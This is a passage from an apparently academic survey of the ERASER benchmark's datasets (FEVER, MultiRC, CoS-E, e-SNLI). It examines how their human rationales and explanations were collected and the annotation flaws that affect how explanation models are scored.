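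The choice of model therefore depended on document length, which complicates comparisons between datasets. If a baseline does worse on BoolQ than on the film reviews, the cause could be a harder task or the weaker word vectors used for BoolQ. Within Evidence Inference, the BERT pipeline differs from the GloVe baselines in both its word vectors and how it selects text, so a gap between their scores doesn't show which one caused it.

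## The shorter-text datasets: FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E

Documents in FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E are usually short enough for BERT to process in one piece. The datasets differ in how much of the reason for a label the text contains. In FEVER, the reason is usually in one sentence of the document, while in MultiRC it is spread over several sentences of the passage. CoS-E questions often don't include it, because the answer depends on everyday knowledge.

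The number of records in each split, from the same breakdown by DeYoung and colleagues, is as follows:

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 97,957 | 6,122 | 6,111 | 4,099 |
| MultiRC | 24,029 | 3,214 | 4,848 | 539 |
| CoS-E | 8,733 | 1,092 | 1,092 | 10,917 |

### FEVER

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 claims. In the original task, a system receives a claim such as "Schindler's List received no awards" and decides whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or lacks the information to do either. Fifty trained annotators produced the claims in two stages (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *FEVER*).

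In the first stage, an annotator read one sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject. The annotator then altered the claims by rewording or negating them, replacing a detail, or making them more general or more specific. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become "Barack Obama visited France".

In the second stage, annotators who knew the page but not the source sentence judged each claim. They saw the introduction of that page and of the pages it linked to, and they could add any other Wikipedia page. They had to choose sentences that would by themselves give a reader strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim, so the evidence always consists of whole sentences. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), the original files identify each evidence sentence by its Wikipedia page and a sentence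 number. DeYoung and colleagues converted these references into token spans.

For the claim about *Schindler's List*, the guidelines give a refuting sentence that begins "It was the recipient of seven Academy Awards" and does not name the film. Annotators could use the page title to work out what "it" meant, but the files do not record when they did so. ERASER's sufficiency score tests a model on the rationale alone, so without the title or surrounding text, the model has to assume that the sentence is about the film in the claim.

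#### What ERASER removed

DeYoung and colleagues deleted the "not enough information" claims and all claims with evidence in more than one document. Refuting "Colin Firth is a Gemini", for example, requires both the actor's page, which gives his date of birth as 10 September 1960, and the page on Gemini, which gives the dates of the sign as 21 May to 21 June.

FEVER's original training data had 109,810 supported or refuted claims, and ERASER keeps 97,957 of them. The 10.8% it drops is close to the 12.15% of claims for which Thorne and colleagues report evidence from several pages. They also report that 16.82% of claims require combining sentences, so only about 5% of the remaining claims should need two or more sentences from the same page. One sentence is therefore enough to support or refute most claims in ERASER's version. Where a record has several pieces of evidence, any one of them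 is usually enough.

The original task was much harder, mainly because a system had to find the evidence in Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues built a pipeline that retrieved five pages, picked five sentences from them and passed these to a neural network that compared them with the claim. They then replaced the first stages with the annotators' choices. Accuracy on the development set, with all three labels, was:

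| What the final network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sentences that the pipeline found | 52.09% |
| Full text of the correct pages | 63.68% |
| Sentences that the annotators chose | 80.82% |

The pipeline's accuracy fell from 52.09% to 32.57% when a prediction also needed correct evidence to count. ERASER gives the system the correct page, so its version of FEVER starts from roughly the conditions in the second row. This version also has only two labels, which raises the expected accuracy of a random guess from a third to a half. A good score on it does not show that a system could check claims against Wikipedia.

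The missing "not enough information" class also contained some of the subtlest decisions. Shakira's Wikipedia page describes her as a Colombian singer, which many readers would take as a refutation of the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough information" here, because a person can hold two citizenships.

A system may also be able to guess some labels from the wording of the claim. In trials, most annotators found it hard to negate a claim except by adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this. If such claims remained common among the refuted ones, a model could learn to associate "not" with "refuted" without reading the document. DeYoung and colleagues helped make this kind of shortcut easier to study by including in their validation set the documents behind FEVER Symmetric, which Schuster and co-workers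 created in 2019 as part of work on reducing bias in fact-checking models.

#### Missing evidence

DeYoung and colleagues count the rationales in FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E as comprehensive "(more or less)" by default, so they did not collect fuller ones. This is generous for FEVER, because under its guidelines annotators were to select just the first of several equally relevant entries, such as films in a list.

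Thorne and colleagues measured how complete the evidence was by asking expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every usable sentence on 1% of the claims. The ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the evidence, though 95.42% of the sentences they chose were valid. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a later competition on the data, also calls the annotators' evidence "often incomplete". The organisers checked any new evidence that the competing systems found and added it to the competition's test set. ERASER took its test data from the original validation set, so it lacks those additions.

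The gap in ERASER is probably smaller than 28%, because the experts searched all of Wikipedia, while ERASER limits each claim to one document. But an actor's film credits may well appear on his own page, and a system that correctly highlights a credit the annotator skipped will lose precision.

### MultiRC

MultiRC stands for Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension. In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that a system could not answer by matching one sentence. Their 871 passages come from seven kinds of text, including news, fiction and school science books. Each question has several proposed answers, any number of which can be correct, so a system can't answer by elimination.

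They collected the questions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay:

1. Five workers read each passage and wrote questions that needed more than one sentence to answer. For each question, the writer gave a correct answer and listed the sentences required.
2. Other workers saw the question with just one of the listed sentences and said whether they could answer it. If a majority could answer from any single sentence, the question failed.
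3. Three workers wrote correct and incorrect answer options.
4. Three more workers checked the questions and options and selected all the correct answers.

The lists of sentences from step 1 became the rationales. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a survey of datasets with human explanations, point out that the lists were originally used to check that each question needed several sentences. That check tests whether any listed sentence is enough by itself, but not whether every listed sentence is needed or whether the writer left out a useful one.

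#### One rationale for every answer

ERASER gives each proposed answer its own record, but all records for a question share one rationale, which causes problems when a proposed answer is false.

One of the dataset's questions, based on a film plot, is "Who is stalking Mary?" In the passage, Mary finds an injured man on the bumper of her jeep and hits him with a golf club. The news later identifies a missing man as Timothy Emser. Mary's boyfriend, Rick, goes to remove evidence from the corpse but dies and ends up in Emser's grave. Emser turns out to be alive and stalks Mary. The correct options are "Timothy" and "The man she hit", and the four wrong ones include "Rick" and "Her Boyfriend".

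Khashabi and colleagues give five sentences as the evidence. These rule Rick out indirectly, by showing that Emser is the stalker, but they do not include the sentence about Rick's death. If a model rejects "Rick" and highlights that sentence, it has found a direct reason, but an overlap score would count the highlight as a mistake.

Even this indirect argument fails when a question has several independent answers. Another passage says that play teaches young mammals skills, that big cats practise hunting when they play, and that games and sports teach children to follow rules and work together. The question asks what children learn from games and sports, and one wrong option is "hunting skills". Sentences showing that children learn to follow rules do not exclude hunting, since children could learn both. To explain why the option is wrong, a highlight would have to include the sentences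 saying that it is big cats that practise hunting.

This is because the question writer listed the evidence in step 1, with one correct answer in mind, before other workers invented the wrong answers in step 3. Nobody marked evidence against any particular option.

As a result, a model could match the human rationales perfectly by choosing sentences based on the question and ignoring the proposed answer. The faithfulness scores may also be misleading for false answers. If a model predicts "false" whenever it finds no support, removing the rationale doesn't change its prediction, so comprehensiveness is low even if the model read the right sentences.

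#### Questions that one sentence can answer

ERASER's copy of MultiRC probably also contains questions that do not need several sentences. Khashabi and colleagues report 9,872 questions, 5,825 of them multi-sentence, with an average of 5.44 options per question. Over 871 passages, the multi-sentence questions would give about 36 options per passage, and all the questions about 62. ERASER has about 60 records per passage. Khashabi and colleagues said they would also release the questions that failed step 2, and many of these seem to have ended up in ERASER. If so, DeYoung and colleagues' description of MultiRC as a dataset whose questions "by construction" depend on several sentences applies to only part of their data.

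Khashabi and colleagues combined the judgements of four workers on each option and measured a human F1 of 81.8%, with every option counted separately. The best automatic baseline, a simple classifier based on word overlap, reached 63.5%.

### CoS-E

CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) adds explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that Talmor and co-workers published in 2019. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The options are "have fun" (the correct answer), "tasty" and "indigestion".

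Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the explanations on Mechanical Turk for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Workers saw the question, the options and the correct answer, and were asked why that answer was the most appropriate. They highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer and then wrote a short explanation. For the hamburger question, a worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

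Only one worker explained each question, so Rajani and colleagues could not compare explanations from different workers and used automatic checks instead. Workers had to highlight something and write at least four words before continuing, and they could not simply copy part of the question or an option. Rajani and colleagues later deleted explanations that followed an uninformative template, such as one stating only that the answer "is the only option that is correct", and had workers write new ones.

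#### Two versions

CoS-E exists in two versions because CommonsenseQA changed while Rajani and colleagues were finishing their work. Version 1.0 has 8,560 explained questions with three answer options each, and version 1.11 has 10,962 with five. Results on the two are not comparable, since a random guess is right a third of the time on version 1.0 and a fifth on version 1.11.

ERASER's CoS-E records have five labels and number 10,917, so they must come from version 1.11. That is 45 fewer than the version contains, because DeYoung and colleagues deleted 45 questions that lacked a usable rationale. They also split the remaining questions into new training, validation and test sets, since CoS-E had explanations only for CommonsenseQA's training and development questions. Nazneen Rajani, the first author on the CoS-E paper, was also a lead author on ERASER.

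The average text in ERASER's version of CoS-E has 28 tokens, because DeYoung and colleagues encoded each question together with its answer options. Rajani and colleagues give average question lengths of 13 and 14 words for two groups of questions in version 1.0, so the five options probably account for most of the rest. Workers could highlight words only in the question. The average highlight has 7.4 tokens, which is 27% of the whole text but around half of the question. A model that marks most of the question will therefore agree fairly well with the human rationale, whether or not it has found the words that matter.

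Some highlights also support wrong answers, because workers had to highlight words in support of the official answer even when it was wrong. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how instructions affect highlighting on 100 CoS-E questions, and they chose only questions with correct labels because the labels are noisy.

#### Why the highlights leave out the reason

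CommonsenseQA's questions are designed to need facts that they do not state, so the highlighted words often leave out a fact needed for the answer, as "pine trees" does in the question about where to find many of them. In the hamburger question, a worker can highlight "hamburger with friends" but not the fact that people usually eat with friends to enjoy their company.

The highlighted words in CoS-E can fit the wrong answers as well as the right one, because the options for a question all come from the same source concept. Rajani and colleagues note that this prevents a system from choosing an option merely because it often occurs with words in the question. "Hamburger" relates to "tasty" and "indigestion" at least as closely as to the correct answer, "have fun". By contrast, "It was the recipient of seven Academy Awards" refutes the claim about *Schindler's List* for any reader who knows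 what "it" refers to.

Rajani and colleagues tested how much information each kind of explanation carries. They gave the BERT classifier the human explanations during both training and evaluation, using the development set of version 1.0. The options were present in every case:

| What the classifier received with the options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question | 63.8% |
| Highlighted words | 53.0% |
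| Question and highlighted words | 70.0% |
| Written explanation | 84.5% |
| Question and written explanation | 89.8% |

The highlighted words alone gave an accuracy of 53.0%, below the 63.8% for the question alone, while the written explanations alone gave 84.5%. This fits the argument that the reason is missing from the question, but the comparison unfairly favours the written explanations, because the workers knew the correct answer and 58% of their explanations contain it. When Rajani and colleagues used only explanations that shared no word with any option, accuracy was 67.6%, not much above that for the question alone. Only 23% of the explanations met this condition, so the result is weak evidence of what a full set of such explanations could do. But much of the gap between the highlighted words and the written explanations probably comes from explanations that name the answer.

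Highlights raised accuracy from 63.8% to 70.0% without adding any words to the question. They may have directed the classifier to the useful words, but they may also have hinted at the answer, since a worker who knows it can reveal it by choosing which words to highlight.

#### The written explanations and their faults

CoS-E's written explanations could in principle supply the missing facts, so how much ERASER loses by leaving them out depends on how good they are.

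Rajani and colleagues collected the CoS-E explanations for a different purpose. They trained a language model, OpenAI's GPT, to write similar explanations, then gave its output to a BERT classifier along with the question. On the development set of version 1.0, this raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%. On the test set of version 1.11, which ERASER uses, the same method scored 55.7%, while BERT without explanations scored 56.7%. Using the human explanations only during training gave 58.2%. The evidence that the explanations help is therefore much weaker for version 1.11, which is harder.

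People did not find the written explanations very informative either. When Rajani and colleagues showed workers only the explanation and the three options from version 1.0, the workers chose the correct answer 52% of the time. Some explanations only rule out the alternatives. One question asks what people could do that involves talking, and the explanation for the answer "confession" is "confession is the only vocal action". This adds almost nothing to the answer but differs enough from the banned template to pass the checks. Rajani and colleagues also found that CommonsenseQA uses feminine pronouns disproportionately in negative contexts, and they warn that CoS-E inherits this bias.

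Later researchers were more critical of CoS-E. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) cites a 2020 study in which Narang and co-workers wrote new explanations for CoS-E questions and found that they overlapped very little with the originals on BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. Low overlap is weak evidence of poor quality, because two good explanations can use different words.

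*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) tested this more directly. One author read the explanations for the development set of version 1.11 and recorded whether each gave away the answer and whether it added background knowledge. Of these, 88.45% added no background knowledge. This is one person's judgement, but the share is so large that a stricter or more lenient reader would probably reach a similar conclusion. The result also means that ERASER lost less by dropping the written part of CoS-E than the argument about missing reasons suggests. Most workers did not write down the missing fact when given space to do so, and researchers who wanted it had to collect new explanations for the same questions.

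## The e-SNLI corpus: highlights and written explanations for natural language inference

Like CoS-E, e-SNLI contains both highlights and written explanations. It is about fifty times larger, and workers built each explanation from the words they had highlighted. ERASER uses only the highlights, but most research on e-SNLI's strengths and faults concerns the written explanations.

### Natural language inference and SNLI

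Natural language inference is the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither, in which case the label is "neutral". FEVER's three original labels (supported, refuted and "not enough information") describe nearly the same relations between a claim and its evidence.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from which e-SNLI takes its sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk received photo captions without the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became the hypotheses, one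 for each label, so the three labels are almost equally common. SNLI has 570,152 pairs.

Using photo captions solved a problem with earlier datasets, which left it unclear whether two sentences described the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, almost no two sentences contradict each other, but if they always assume it, a sentence about a judge's appointment contradicts one about somebody's lunch, because the events are different. When both sentences describe one photo, a worker can safely assume that "the dog" is the same dog at the same moment.

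Four more people labeled about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels matched in 98% of these pairs, and all five matched in 58%. The 2% without a majority have no official label, and researchers normally leave them out.

In 2018, Gururangan and co-workers documented a serious weakness in SNLI. A model they trained on the hypotheses alone predicted the correct label 67% of the time, twice the rate of random guessing. Some words are strong clues to the label. "Animal" and "outdoors" occur mostly in entailed hypotheses, "friends" and "old" in neutral ones, and "nobody" and "sleeping" in contradictions. This is probably because workers had habits, such as making a detail more general when they needed a true caption. As with Evidence Inference, a correct label is therefore weak evidence that a model used the whole input.

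### How workers highlighted and explained

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, asked Mechanical Turk workers why each pair had its label. A worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote an explanation using those words. The highlighting rules depended on the label:

| Label | Words to highlight |
|---|---|
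| Entailment | At least one in the premise; words in the hypothesis were optional |
| Contradiction | At least one in the premise and one in the hypothesis |
| Neutral | At least one in the hypothesis; none allowed in the premise |

Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the reason for barring highlights in the premise of neutral pairs. Workers tended to look for details in the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, when they should have looked for claims in the hypothesis that the premise did not support. The rule steered them toward those unsupported claims.

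The web page rejected an explanation unless it passed these checks:

- It had at least three tokens.
- It did not copy the premise or the hypothesis.
- It used at least half of the highlighted words, with the same spelling. Requiring all of them might have forced workers into ungrammatical sentences.
- It also used words that the worker had not highlighted, since an explanation has to connect the key words.

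Camburu and colleagues also gave workers instructions that software could not enforce. They asked workers to focus on the differences between the two sentences and to write explanations that made sense without the sentence pair. For example, "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women".

Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three. The paper reports 6,325 workers with an average of 860 explanations each, but that would total more than five million. The thesis gives the average as 86, which fits the size of the corpus. The standard deviation is 403, so a small group of workers must have written a large share of the explanations, and their phrasing probably shapes the corpus.

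### One premise with three labels

Bowman and colleagues' instructions to workers include the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with a hypothesis for each label. The highlights and explanations in this table are invented, but they follow e-SNLI's rules:

| Label | Hypothesis | Marked in premise | Marked in hypothesis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | dogs, field | animals, outdoors | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
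| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | none | puppies, stick | Not all dogs are puppies, and dogs can run without chasing a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | running | sitting | Dogs cannot be running and sitting at the same time. |

Explaining the entailment requires two arguments, that dogs are animals and that a field is outdoors, because the hypothesis doesn't follow if either fails. The neutral and contradiction labels each require only one. The worker can justify the neutral label by mentioning the puppies but not the stick, and can justify the contradiction by noting that "running" conflicts with "sitting", without mentioning that a field and a couch also conflict.

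In this example, the highlighted words "dogs", "field", "animals" and "outdoors" do not show which word goes with which, or that every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. Camburu and colleagues made this argument against explanations that consist only of extracted words. A model might mark all four words and still have wrongly learned that every animal is a dog.

### Template answers and the error rate

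Some workers passed the checks with uninformative explanations, such as "Two dogs are running through a field implies there are animals outdoors." Camburu and colleagues listed common templates of this kind, including "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs and "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]" for contradictions. A program filled each template with the sentences of the pair and compared the result with the worker's explanation. Workers wrote new explanations for the 11% of the dataset where fewer than ten single-character edits separated the two.

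The filter missed some explanations that copied a full sentence. *NILE* (2020), which used e-SNLI to train models that generate explanations, removed every training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or hypothesis. This left about 532,000 examples, so the removed ones made up roughly 3% of the published training set.

To estimate quality, Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 random explanations by hand. For entailment, an explanation that gave k of the n necessary arguments scored k/n, so "Dogs are animals" alone would score one half in the example. For the other labels, one correct argument earned full marks. Uninformative explanations scored zero. The error rates were:

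| Label | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 19.55% |
| Neutral | 7.26% |
| Contradiction | 9.38% |
| All | 9.62% |

The error rate for entailment is higher partly because the grading is stricter. Workers had a reason to write short answers and often gave only one argument. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also mostly repeats part of the premise, so workers had little to explain and simply restated it. The same team designed, collected and graded the data, so an outside grader might have found a different rate.

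### Predicting and explaining

Camburu and colleagues built their models on InferSent, an existing network for sentence pairs. InferSent uses LSTMs to turn the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v. A classifier then predicts the label from u, v, and their elementwise absolute difference and product.

Camburu and colleagues first tested whether a model that sees only the hypothesis can produce correct explanations as well as correct labels. They trained one model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and another to predict labels from it. On the first 100 test pairs, the labels were correct 66 times, while the explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. They conclude that producing a correct explanation from shortcuts in the hypothesis is about ten times as hard as producing a correct label. This ratio overstates the difference, because random guessing gets a third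 of the labels right but almost no explanations. An explanation also often has to mention the premise, which the model never saw. The result supports the narrower point that a correct explanation is harder to produce by accident than a correct label.

Next they compared two ways of combining the tasks. In the label-first model, the classifier predicts a label, and an LSTM then writes an explanation from the same sentence features, starting with the predicted label as a word. Training minimises a weighted sum:

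total loss = α · (label loss) + (1 − α) · (explanation loss)

The explanation loss is much larger than the label loss because it adds up an error for every word, and the weight α compensates for this. An α of 0.6 gave the best label accuracy on the validation set.

In the explanation-first approach, one network generates an explanation from the premise and hypothesis, and a second network predicts the label from that explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues tried this with and without attention, which lets the first network use individual words from both sentences when generating the explanation.

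| Model | Label accuracy | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only (InferSent) | 84.01% | – | – |
| Label first | 83.96% | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explanation first, no attention | 81.59% | 24.14 | 49.80% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 27.58 | 64.27% |

The last column comes from manual grading of the first 100 test pairs and includes only those whose label the model predicted correctly, which was 80 pairs for the label-first model. Writing an explanation after the label barely reduced accuracy, but only about a third of the explanations were correct. Writing the explanation first lowered accuracy by more than two points and nearly doubled the share of correct explanations when the network had attention.

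These models differed in more than the order of their steps. Camburu and colleagues chose the label-first model's settings for label accuracy and the explanation-first models' settings for text quality. Attention alone added about 14 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the order itself matters. Each percentage is also based on around 80 graded explanations, so chance could shift any of them by about ten points.

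BLEU is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. When Camburu and colleagues scored the third human explanation for each test pair against the other two, BLEU was 22.51. The label-first model almost matched this, even though most of its explanations were wrong. According to *In Crowd Veritas*, a later model, E-BART, reached 32.70 on the same test, with a label accuracy of 90.1%. A score well above the agreement between people suggests that a model can raise its BLEU score by learning the most typical wording. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) attributes the problem to the varied wording in e-SNLI, which leads researchers to compare only 50 to 100 explanations by hand. The problem extends beyond e-SNLI. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) found that automatic scores on a question-answering dataset correlated poorly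 with people's ratings.

### When the wording gives the label away

The explanation-first design resembles hard selection because the network that chooses the label receives only the explanation. This works only if the explanation identifies its label, which it does not always do. "A woman is a person" could explain why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Such ambiguity is rare in e-SNLI. A network given only the human explanations chose the correct label for 96.83% of the test pairs, far more than InferSent did from the sentence pairs.

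Part of the reason is that workers knew the label, but the form of their sentences also matters. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, found that explanations largely follow templates specific to each label:

- Entailment: "X implies Y."
- Neutral: "Just because X, doesn't mean Y."
- Contradiction: "One cannot X and Y simultaneously."

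These differ from the templates that the filter removed, because X and Y are now a few key words, not whole sentences. Camburu and colleagues regard them as a natural result of the task, not of their collection rules. Either way, the first network of the explanation-first model could predict "contradiction" for a bad reason, such as the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis, and then generate "One cannot" followed by two verbs. The second network needs only the opening words to output the right label. The explanation may then hide why the model chose the label, as a highlight can when its position encodes the label. Here the human explanations already contain the code.

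The 96.83% therefore reflects information in both the arguments and their phrasing, so it does not measure how good the reasons are. Neither paper separates the two, which could be done by, for example, removing the template words and training the network again on the remaining text.

### A search for contradictory explanations

*Make Up Your Mind!* used the templates for another purpose, to test whether the explanation-first model with attention would contradict itself about the same premise. The search had four steps:

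1. Train a second network to work backwards. Given a premise and an explanation, it produces a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. Take an explanation that the original model wrote for a test pair, and make statements that contradict it. One method deletes "not". Another rewrites the explanation in another label's template, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
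3. Give each contradictory statement and the original premise to the backwards network, which produces a new hypothesis.
4. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

One premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." For the easier hypothesis "The guy is outside", it wrongly predicted contradiction and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

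Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 such contradictions, 540 of them distinct. Some generated hypotheses were nonsense, such as a child "riding a helmet with a helmet on training", so Camburu and colleagues checked 100 distinct cases by hand and judged 82 realistic. They estimated that about 443 of the distinct contradictions came from realistic inputs, a success rate of 4.51%.

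This probably underestimates how many contradictions the model can produce, because step 4 misses any contradiction with slightly different wording. But three manual searches of the model's output found none, so ordinary use might expose few of them. The 4.51% comes from a deliberate search and doesn't measure how often a user would see a contradiction.

When explanations contradict each other, at least one may misrepresent how the model reached its answer, or the model may have reasoned badly about one of the pairs. Bad reasoning deserves more weight than usual for the model in this test, because its explanation determines the label. When the model wrote that snowboarding is not done outside, it also gave the wrong label.

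### Effects on other data

Camburu and colleagues hoped that training on explanations would also teach a network to represent sentences better. They froze the sentence encoder from the label-first model and trained simple classifiers on its output for ten other tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and question type. They compared this encoder with plain InferSent and with a version that learned to reproduce the premise and hypothesis, which they included to check whether any benefit came merely from learning to generate text.

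Training on explanations gave significantly better results than InferSent on four tasks and significantly worse results on one. Training to reproduce the sentences helped on two tasks and hurt on six, so generating text alone was not enough. Camburu and colleagues conclude that explanations lead to better sentence representations overall. But the gains are very small. On one opinion task, for example, accuracy rose from 88.46% to 88.78%.

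They also applied the label-first model directly to two other inference datasets. SICK-E has fairly simple sentences like SNLI's, while MultiNLI covers many kinds of written and spoken English. The model's label accuracy was 53.54% on SICK-E and 57.16% on MultiNLI, compared with 53.27% and 57.00% for InferSent. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* draws no conclusion about whether explanations help on unfamiliar data.

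The model was trained on sentences about photos, and its written explanations transferred to other datasets much worse than its labels did. Among the pairs it labeled correctly in the first 100 of each test set, 30.64% of the explanations were correct on SICK-E and only 1.92% on MultiNLI, where most were nonsense or off topic.

### e-SNLI in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues dropped the written explanations from e-SNLI but otherwise changed little. The 911,938 training items in their overview are documents, not premise-hypothesis pairs, because they stored each premise and hypothesis separately.

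That figure is still puzzling, because two documents per pair would make 1,098,618. DeYoung and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the highlighting rules probably do. If they counted only documents with marked words, a neutral pair would contribute one document, since nobody could mark its premise, and other pairs would normally contribute two. With equally common labels, every three pairs would then yield five documents. The result is very close to the published counts in all three splits:

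| Split | Pairs | Two documents per pair | Five documents per three pairs | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 549,309 | 1,098,618 | 915,515 | 911,938 |
| Validation | 9,823 | 19,646 | 16,372 | 16,328 |
| Test | 9,807 | 19,614 | 16,345 | 16,299 |

The small remaining difference fits entailment pairs in which a worker marked only the premise, as the rules allowed.

The rule for neutral pairs also affects ERASER's overlap scores. For the hypothesis about puppies, a model might reasonably mark "dogs" in the premise as well as "puppies" in the hypothesis, because the label depends on comparing them. The scores count "dogs" as a mistake, although the web page did not let workers mark it.

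Under the same rule, entailment and contradiction both require a highlight in the premise, so a human rationale without one must belong to a neutral pair. In ERASER's BERT pipeline, the label classifier trains on human rationales, so it could learn to predict "neutral" whenever the premise is missing, whatever the marked words mean. A selector trained on the same rationales could learn to leave the premise unmarked for neutral pairs. The pipeline would then match human rationales well and predict many neutral labels correctly without showing why the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

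DeYoung and colleagues list e-SNLI's rationales as more or less comprehensive by default. This is most plausible for entailment, where workers had to justify every new part of the hypothesis, though the high error rate for that label shows that many did not. For contradiction and neutral pairs, the instructions encouraged workers to give every reason but required only one. A model that marks "field" and "couch" can therefore score zero against a worker who marked only "running" and "sitting". Each test pair has three sets of highlights, which reduces this problem when workers chose different reasons and makes it possible to measure agreement between annotators.

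### Training and prompting language models

Recent research uses e-SNLI mainly with large pretrained models, which write far more fluent explanations than the LSTMs of 2018. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) tested whether explanations from language models can replace human ones as extra input to a classifier. On e-SNLI, GPT-4o's explanations raised accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points over a classifier without explanations, depending on the prompt. Of the three other models tested, Gemma2 produced the smallest gain, about 8 points. Human explanations raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points more than GPT-4o's.

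Together, these figures imply that human explanations raised accuracy by about 29 points. As with CoS-E, the workers knew the correct answer, and here their explanations reveal it almost every time, so the gain does not show that people reason better than GPT-4o about photo captions.

Results are also mixed when models learn to write explanations before answering, as the explanation-first model did. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, with and without reasoning steps written by GPT-3.5. They call these steps "rationales", although they are free-text explanations and not highlights. Accuracy rose by more than 40% on each of the four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 datasets overall. Harder tasks tended to benefit more. Natural language inference was one of the seven kinds of task, but e-SNLI's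 workers did not write the training text, so the study does not show how e-SNLI's own explanations would affect accuracy. It does show that explaining first can lower accuracy in newer models as well as older ones.

Other work tries to make the written explanations more faithful by combining them with marked words, much as e-SNLI's workers did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a method that guides T5 and BART, two pretrained text generators, with highlighted words or with links between words in the premise and words in the hypothesis. On e-SNLI, the share of explanations that failed its faithfulness test fell from 20.60% to 11.00% when links guided T5, and from 24.45% to 14.75% when highlights guided BART. Links suit T5 on this dataset because the label depends on how words in the two sentences relate, which highlights alone do not record.

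Prompting can produce both highlights and written explanations without any training. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) describes tests in which the openly available models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B chose a label, copied one to three spans from the input and wrote a short explanation. For inputs in languages other than English, the models wrote the explanation either in the same language or in English. English explanations may be easier for many researchers to check, but the spans copied alongside them scored worse on both of ERASER's measures of faithfulness to the model's prediction, with lower comprehensiveness and higher sufficiency. This pattern held across five versions of the prompt.

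## How the human rationales were collected and how far people agree

ERASER's overlap scores treat human highlights as the correct answer. This works only if the highlights include the evidence a good reader would accept, and if another careful reader would mark roughly the same words.

The original highlights in Movie Reviews, Evidence Inference and BoolQ do not meet the first condition, because annotators only had to mark enough evidence to justify the label. A model loses precision when it marks other valid evidence, and its recall measures only how much of the marked evidence it found. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in at least some of the test documents in these three datasets, so that recall would measure how much of the full evidence a model finds.

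### Who did the new marking

They hired film-review readers and medical professionals through Upwork, a website for freelance work, and BoolQ workers through Mechanical Turk.

| | Movie Reviews | Evidence Inference | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Two fluent English speakers | Four medical professionals | Three workers per document |
| Documents | 200 | 125 | 199 |
| Average time per document | 5 minutes | 31 minutes | 21 minutes |
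| Pay | $8.50 an hour | About $13 a document | $1.50 a document |
| Check on quality | Six reviews compared with the team's own marks | Pilot of three documents | Over 10,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate above 98% |

The medical professionals earned about $25 an hour and the BoolQ workers about $4.30. DeYoung and colleagues say they did not expect the BoolQ task to take so long and did not intend the low rate.

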